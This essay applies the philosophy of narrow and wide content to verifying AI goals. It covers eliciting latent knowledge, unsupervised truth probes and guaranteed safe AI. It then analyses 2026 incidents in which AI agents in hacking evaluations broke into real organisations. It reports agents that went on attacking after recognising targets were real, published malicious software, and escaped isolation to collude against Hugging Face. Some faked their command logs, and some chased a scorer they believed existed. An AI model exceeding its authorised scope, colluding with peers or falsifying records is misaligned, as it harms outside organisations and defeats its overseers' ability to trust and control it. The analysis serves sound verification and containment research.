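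"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls its project "narrow" elicitation because it seeks answers only to straightforward questions, where someone who understood the situation would have no doubt about the right answer. This is a different sense of the word from the one in "narrow content", and many of these answers depend on history. If somebody removes a chair at 7:05 and puts an identical one in its place, "it's the same chair that has been there the whole time" is false, however the room looks now. Similarly, the owner of the vault would want to know whether the guard on the camera is the one she hired or a double.

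Another of their examples resembles Putnam's story about water. An AI understands that viruses cause flu, but the people questioning it think the cause is miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the people ask whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to say yes if the guests caught flu, because something real produced the usual pattern of illness and "miasma" is these people's word for it. If someone had poisoned each guest instead, the answer should be no, even though the people might not be able to tell the difference. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy. The example shows that a reporter may need a theory of what its questioners' words refer to, even if the verifier describes the AI's own states in purely narrow terms.

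The Alignment Research Center's researchers assume that such a translation exists. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, they imagine that the AI's model and the human's model both reflect the same underlying reality, so one can be mapped to the other. But they don't know how to find the right mapping, and a search for any mapping that fits the observations might produce the human simulator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* avoids the question by assuming that the developers and the agent use the same variables and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. Its theorems therefore show that honesty would be hard to guarantee even if somebody had solved the problem of reference.

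### Looking for truth in the activations

Some researchers have tried to find what a model takes to be true without using any known answers. One method, *contrast-consistent search*, starts with pairs of prompts such as "Is this claim true? Yes" and "Is this claim true? No". The researchers record the model's activations for each prompt, and subtract the "Yes" average from the "Yes" activations and the "No" average from the "No" activations to reduce the effect of the words themselves. They then train a probe to give the two prompts in each pair confident and opposite scores, because if "Yes" is right, "No" must be wrong.

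Other properties besides truth behave this way. For example, "a character in the prompt agrees with the claim" and "the character does not agree with the claim" are also opposites. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether such properties mislead this method and several others. They used mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, and in some tests they added a note that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The methods did worse when the added property was prominent. On a set of political comments, most methods identified whether a comment leaned left or right, even when the prompt asked whether it was factually correct.

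Two other conditions caused trouble. In one, nearly all the training examples had the same answer, as when a developer looks for rare malicious code among mostly harmless programs. In the other, some questions had no definite answer, and the methods should have shown low confidence. No technique did reliably well under any of the three conditions. Training on easy questions with known answers didn't solve the problem, and combining methods only partly helped. The experiments used versions of Llama 3.1, which are well behind the leading models of 2026, so the effects may be larger or smaller now. But a more capable model could also have more properties that behave like truth.

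The methods that use no labels bear directly on the externalist's point, because they can find a line in the activations with true claims towards one end and false claims towards the other, but can't show which end is which. Canavan and colleagues chose the direction that agreed better with the known answers. This was reasonable in an experiment, and a developer could do the same with easy questions about the vault. But then the label "true" comes from someone who has checked the state of the world, and the developer has to hope that it still applies to claims about thefts nobody can see.

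Researchers have had more success when the hidden knowledge was about the model itself. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations.

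This result favours internalists, but it doesn't help much with the vault. Training fixed the secret word, so every copy of the model has the same one, and an auditor who finds it has nothing further to check. In the vault, even after finding that the AI represents the diamond as safe, the auditor still has to check whether the diamond is safe.

### What remains of the dispute

Suppose the externalist accepts that the diamond's location is a separate fact about the environment, and the internalist accepts that someone must connect the AI's internal states with people and diamonds before using those states to check a safety requirement. They would then give the verifier much the same instructions. She should find out how the AI works, what is in the vault, and which things in the vault activate each relevant internal state. The externalist may say that the last of these helps determine the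 states' content, and the internalist may call it another fact about the surroundings, but this difference in wording doesn't affect whether a door closes on someone.

A verifier can't assume that the internal state that tracked guards in the vault will also track people in a sculpture museum, where many of the upright shapes are statues. Each new site may need a new check, even though the weights are the same.

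The externalist's point about people also applies only to a verifier who relies on what the AI believes or wants. A verifier who could fill in every term of the formula for harm would need the concept of a person to count the deaths, but she wouldn't have to decide which of the AI's internal states were about people. Nobody can do this calculation for a complicated system in an open environment, which is one reason to look for its beliefs and goals. Wide content is therefore more a practical aid to a verifier with limited information than a strict requirement for ruling out harm.

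### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose doing at least part of the calculation. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier*, which in their usage is software or a procedure rather than a person, produces a proof or a numerical bound showing how far the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

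They explain the need for a world model by contrasting two kinds of specification. A world model lets us check how outcomes relate to inputs, for example that the diamond never leaves the building. Without one, we can check only how outputs relate to inputs, for example that the AI never sends the command to unlock the door after midnight. This is the same distinction as between an agent's deeds and its outputs.

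If the verifier can show that the AI's outputs satisfy the specification, the guarantee holds even if nobody understands how the AI works. But the specification still has to say what counts as a person. One option Dalrymple and colleagues describe is to write the specification in formal logic and use neural networks to connect human concepts with physical states. Someone would then have to check whether the network for "person" responded to the kneeling cleaner. This may be easier than finding the concept inside the AI, because the developers can design the network for the purpose and test it separately.

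Their example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice shows the choice between the two approaches. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so a specification that rules out actual harm needs a very detailed world model. The developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they need a reliable way to find out what it believes. This requirement also permits advice that the chatbot wrongly believes to be safe.

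The main objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that the model doesn't have to be complete, since the detail it needs depends on the specification, and that it can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the AI provably satisfies the specification within the model for *n* steps, then it should satisfy it in reality with a probability of at least

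(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Using the formula keeps people from claiming too much, but the guarantee may be too weak for a vault that has to work for years. Someone must also estimate ε, and the hardest errors to include are those nobody has thought of, such as a new way to fool the sensors.

Their second reply is that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world that well, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is plausible for those scenarios, but it doesn't follow that the developers can have such a model in a form they understand. The problem in the vault example was that the owners couldn't read the predictor, however accurate it was. The reply also doesn't cover harms that need no planning, such as a robot arm dropping a block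 on someone's hand.

They also argue that every strategy for making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes those assumptions explicit. This is their strongest reply, and it applies to anyone who approves an AI after reading its goals, whether the goals are stated in narrow or wide terms. But it does not show that a detailed model is always the best choice, because a strategy with fewer assumptions, such as having a guard inspect the diamond every hour, may be more dependable than a long proof.

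The two can work together. In their self-driving car example, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold while the car is driving, and switch to a backup system if they don't. A monitor for the vault might weigh the pedestal and lock the building if the weight changed. It would need a scale that a thief couldn't tamper with, and Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a proposal for sensors and other hardware with built-in tamper detection. An inspector would still have to check that the vault's scale was one of these, and that the stone on it was the diamond when someone first switched the scale on.

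## Security tests of 2026 in which AI agents reached real organisations

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies discovered that some of the networks they used to test how well their models could break into computer systems were connected to the internet. The companies had believed that these networks contained nothing real, but the models broke into organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

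Many of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The testers give a model a fictional scenario, hide secret information (the flag) on another machine, and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. The model's commands are harmless in a sealed network, but on the internet the same commands can expose a company's data.

### What the agents took their targets to be

The most detailed account from a company is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that in six of them, Claude models had gained access to real systems at three organisations. Irregular, an independent firm that runs security tests for AI developers, had supplied the environments. The prompt described the environment to the models as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online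 because the two companies had misunderstood each other. The earliest case dated from April, and neither company noticed the open connection until July.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. The invented company in the scenario happened to share its name with a real website. When the model had trouble reaching its simulated target, it found the real company online, assumed it was the intended target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never caused it to stop.

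In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public registry, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry removed it. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and never reconsidered. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, which it took to be simulated. It later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

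Google's case came to light in September. According to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*, Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, said that during a test run by Irregular in May, Gemini had accessed three websites it thought were within the scope of the test. She said it had stopped hacking in all three cases, but reports disagree about why. Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* reports that it stopped once it had confirmed that it had access, whereas TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that it stopped once it recognised that the organisations were real. The difference matters because an agent that stops once it has achieved its aim has shown no restraint. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026)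 reports that Google considered its safety checks to have worked as intended and so saw no need to announce the matter.

Much less is known about Meta's model. Meta said in a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said that the model also changed the victim's internal systems. Irregular told NPR (2026) that the incident was of the same nature as Anthropic's, but Meta would not say more about what its model had done. Irregular's comparison concerns how the model got online, so it doesn't establish whether the model took the other company's service to be part of the exercise.

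In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them that Hugging Face was a target, and METR saw no case in which an agent decided that attacking it was an intended part of the task. One agent observed that the user had authorised only the target server.

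METR based that finding on scans of 10 to 30 transcripts sampled from an early set of 285, and AI agents that were often unreliable did much of the reading. The scans looked for signs that the agents in the transcripts knew their behaviour was unintended, but did not check whether they thought Hugging Face was real. Some evidently did. One described what it had found as a "real" security breach, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because this would be social engineering outside the sandbox.

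### What the model's insides could have predicted

Anthropic's first incident is close to a controlled version of the case of two copies of a database agent, one in a sandbox and one on a live system. If Irregular had built a convincing imitation of the real company's website inside a sealed network, a second copy of Opus 4.7 placed there with the same prompt would have received the same text as the online copy, at least for a while. The two would have been internal duplicates, and both would have attacked while trying to complete the exercise.

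A verifier with the weights could have predicted that the model would probably try to break in if the prompt set a capture-the-flag task, denied that there was internet access and set no limits on where to look, and if the model could reach a machine with the right name. She could also have predicted how to prevent the attack. Anthropic thinks that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. Anyone could check this claim about the model's policy by running the original prompt and the clearer one many times each in a sealed network.

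She could not learn from the weights whether the machines were online, whether the name in the scenario belonged to anybody, or who owned the systems that responded. The testers could have found out all three, but had not. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. In the formula for the probability of harm, the testers had in effect entered zero for the share of runs on a live network.

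However, real environments tend to contain evidence that they are real. Oscar's twin could live his whole life without any sign that his lakes contained XYZ, but Mythos 5 had to find an email provider that would accept it, and at one point tried to raise money for a phone number. Suppose that after reading the prompt, a model gives odds of 1 to 99 that it is on the real internet. If it then meets an obstacle that is 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds become 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%. A second, independent obstacle that is equally strong evidence makes them 400 to 99, or about 80%. A model could therefore have reasonably believed at the start of such a run that it was all a simulation, but not by the middle.

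Mythos 5, by contrast, concluded that its environment was staged. It did not recognise the certificate authorities behind its secure connections, though they were genuine, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof of staging. The date was correct, and any system with a correctly set clock would have shown it. A model that reasons this way will classify all its real work as simulated once it has been in use for long enough.

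### A company that existed only in the scenario

In the first incident, the wide content of the model's goal would have obscured the danger, not revealed it as an externalist might hope. Irregular had made up a company, and the prompt used the name Irregular had given it. If the model deferred to the people who wrote the prompt, as Burge's patient defers to his doctor, then its goal was to break into a company that did not exist. A verifier who traced the name to its source would have reported this correctly, and might well have concluded that no real company was in danger.

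The model attacked the real company because it mistook it for the fictional one. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports the same mistake in one of Google's cases, where Gemini guessed a password to enter the service of a company that shared its name with an invented one. In both cases, the name in the prompt could not have referred to the real firm. To foresee the attacks, a tester needed to search for the invented names online.

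One could object that the model was aiming at whichever reachable company went by that name, not at the fictional company in particular. On that reading, its goal was about the victim once the search had led there. The weights and the prompt may not settle which reading is right. Either way, *whoever answers to this name* is the description that predicts the attack, and both copies share it. The externalist's reply about catastrophes still holds, but the missing information was a fact about the network.

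### Agents that had evidence and went on

Anthropic concludes that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on the model's understanding of its situation, and that no model in these runs was pursuing a goal of its own. This account fits Mythos 5 fairly well, and it fits the research model for as long as that model thought its targets were simulated. Opus 4.7 is harder to excuse, because it had worked out that the company was real.

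An agent can believe both that a target is real and that attacking it is allowed, as professional security testers do when they attack real systems with permission. Anthropic's post is not quite consistent about which of these beliefs Opus 4.7 had. According to its account of the incident, the model reasoned in two of the four runs that the real company must be part of the exercise. The post's later analysis gives this as the explanation for every run in which the model recognised a real system and kept going. If the earlier account is accurate, the model recognised in the other two runs that its target was real and continued without any reported reasoning that it had permission.

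This excuse applies less to the OpenAI agents, since they often acknowledged that their actions were outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in the attack. One gave the reasons "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found only one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another that decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

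These beliefs are internal states that an audit could look for. The auditor needs to find out what the agent does when it represents its target as somebody else's property and the attack as forbidden. If the agent continues the attack in that state, the fault is in the agent and would exist even in a perfectly sealed network. For this test, the auditor therefore does not have to settle whether the target was real.

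Almost all the evidence about the models' beliefs in these cases comes from their written reasoning, a kind of testimony that goal verification is supposed to do without. There is some reason to trust it more than a statement made to a user. The OpenAI agents worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts an agent had faked the recorded output of at least one command. Yet they showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scoring program to read it. A model that did expect this might write more carefully, so an auditor would do well to check the written reasoning against the model's activations.

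The agents' reasons for the attack also support Segal's point about phlogiston. Many of their tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. The agents had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks, but believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, METR's automated analysis classified 97 as wanting access to this scorer or information about it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Their belief in the scorer explains why hundreds of them broke into a real company instead. To predict the attack, a verifier would have needed to know what the agents believed about the scorer, but not whether the belief was true.

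### Measuring whether a model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that, according to researchers, the leading models appear to have this awareness. The usual worry is that a model that recognises tests will behave well in them and differently elsewhere. In the security tests, the models instead mistook real systems for test equipment.

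A figure for how often a model recognises tests cannot reveal this error. Suppose a model labels 90% of its tests as tests. That sounds like good recognition, but if it also labels 85% of its real work as tests, it can hardly tell the two apart. A simple measure is the difference between the rates:

discrimination = P(model thinks "test" | test) − P(model thinks "test" | real)

The difference here is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The second rate is harder to collect because somebody has to examine what the model thinks during real work.

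Anthropic's six runs are a very small sample. The model ended with the right answer in five and the wrong answer in one. In the sixth run, which was one of the five, the research model reached the right answer only after it had broken in, and a measurement taken at the end would not show that. An auditor would need to record the model's estimate at each step, or at least at the step before it does something irreversible.

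Evaluation awareness also complicates the obvious test for the fault in Opus 4.7. An auditor could build a sealed network that convincingly appears to belong to an outsider, and see whether the model stops. If the model carries on, it may be indifferent to outsiders, or it may have guessed correctly that the outsider is invented.

Suppose the auditor runs this test 100 times on each of two models, and each stops 57 times. The first model believed the signs that it was on the real internet in 60 runs, and stopped in 57 of those. In the other 40 it recognised the test and carried on. The second model believed the signs in all 100 runs and stopped in 57. If they behaved the same way on the real internet, the first would stop in 95% of the cases where it realised where it was, and the second in 57%. Only evidence about what each model believed can distinguish them. Of everything in these events,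 this best supports the internalist, because the auditor is missing a fact about the model.

The remedies would also differ, because the first model needs to get better at recognising real systems, while the second already recognises them and needs to give more weight to what it finds. Anthropic suggests cautiously that newer models may respond more appropriately, because the only one that stopped was the most recent of the three. One run is weak evidence, since a model that stops only half the time would produce the same result half the time. If a model stopped in all of 59 independent runs, an auditor could be about 95% confident that it stops at least 95% of the time, because a model that stopped less often would have less than a 5% chance of doing so (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048).

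Another approach is to rely less on what the model believes. Anthropic says that, whatever Mythos 5 believed, the lengths it went to to publish the software fell short of ideal behaviour. A developer could train a model never to publish harmful software in a public registry, even when it believes it is in a simulation. A verifier could then check its outputs against that rule without having to find out what the model thinks is real. However, such a model would be less useful for finding out how dangerous its successors are.

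### Narrowness relative to a set of environments

So far a content has been either narrow or wide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's suggestion that narrowness can be relative to a set of possibilities gives a more useful notion for these tests. Write c(s, e) for the content that an internal state *s* has in environment *e*. The content is narrow relative to a set of environments E if

c(s, e) = c(s, e′) for every *e* and *e′* in E

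If E contains every possible environment, this is narrowness in the ordinary sense. If E contains only one, every content is narrow, because there is no second environment in which it could differ. Between these extremes, narrowness comes in degrees. A content that stays the same across a set of environments is narrower than one that stays the same across only part of that set. Some contents cannot be ranked this way, because each is constant across environments where the other varies.

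We could describe the state that guided Opus 4.7 towards its target as representing *a machine built for this exercise*. This description is correct in every sealed network that Irregular might have built, because the model can reach only machines that Irregular put there. The content is therefore constant across that set of networks. It is no longer constant if the set includes even one network with an open connection, because there the same state may be tracking a company's live database. The description *a machine that seems to hold the flag* is correct in both kinds of network, so its content is narrower.

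This explains how the testers could describe the models as attacking practice targets and be right about thousands of runs but wrong about six, even though nothing in the models had changed. They were using a content that was narrow relative to the environments they had in mind. In the ordinary sense it was wide all along, as an externalist will say. But so is nearly every description that people find useful, and using one does no harm as long as the set of environments is written down and somebody checks that the system is still within it.

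### A certificate limited to stated environments

A verifier who wrote the set down might certify something like this:

This model's attacks hit only equipment built for the exercise when no machine on the network has a route to the public internet and the testers own every machine the agent can reach.

The claim is true, and the events of 2026 did not refute it. When Irregular's machines turned out to be online, the certificate did not apply because the network was outside the set it covered, so it gave no basis for any conclusion about what the model would hit. A misconfiguration voids this kind of certificate without changing the model or the certificate.

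Even a small chance of being outside the set can dominate the risk. Let δ be the probability that a network is misconfigured, and suppose that harm is impossible inside the set. Then

P(harm) = δ × P(harm | misconfigured)

If one network in a hundred has an open connection, and the model attacks an outsider in 30% of the runs on those networks, the probability of harm is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 per run. Over 100,000 runs, that would be about 300 attacks by a model certified to make none. Anthropic's count of six in 141,006 runs is far lower, but it can't be used to estimate either factor because the company has not said how many of those runs had both a working connection and a reason to use it.

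The certificate is also weak because it would be true of any model. Even the most malicious agent can attack only the equipment inside a sealed network, so the safety comes entirely from the network. To learn something about the model, the verifier has to certify how it responds to its inputs, for example that it stops in at least 95% of the runs in which it comes to believe that a machine belongs to an outsider. She can test this claim in a sealed network, and it would still hold if someone accidentally left a connection open. It does assume that the model will respond to real signs of an outsider as it did to the ones she invented. That assumption could be false, but an open connection would not make it false.

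Testers could avoid the first certificate's problem by keeping every network sealed, but Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, reports that Irregular considers internet access necessary for testing these capabilities fully. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access deliberately, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 actions in July by which Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created false identities and sent deceptive emails. Because they had internet access without any misconfiguration, a certificate for sealed networks would have been irrelevant from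 the start.

A certificate can also lapse through the agents' own actions, as OpenAI's agents show. They started in separate containers meant to keep them apart, but discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and found their own ways onto the internet. Their environment was inside the intended set at first, or nearly so, and their actions took them out of it. A verifier therefore has to show that the set is closed, meaning that nothing the agent is at all likely to do in any environment in the set would take it outside the set. This depends on both the network and the agent's policy, so inspecting only the network or only the weights could not establish it.

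Their inputs had changed as well. An agent that reads thousands of messages from other agents, some asking it to sacrifice its own run for the group, is in a different environment from one that reads only its task. Tests on single agents would not have covered this, even with the same weights, task and network restrictions.

In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter about the incidents, calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. A simple containment requirement could be that, before each run, a program inside the network tries to reach an outside address, and the test does not start if the program succeeds. This check might have caught the open connections in Irregular's environments if it had tried the same routes as the models. It would have helped much less at OpenAI, where agents opened new routes after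 the runs had begun. There, the check would have had to repeat for as long as any agent was running, on a machine that the agents could not alter.
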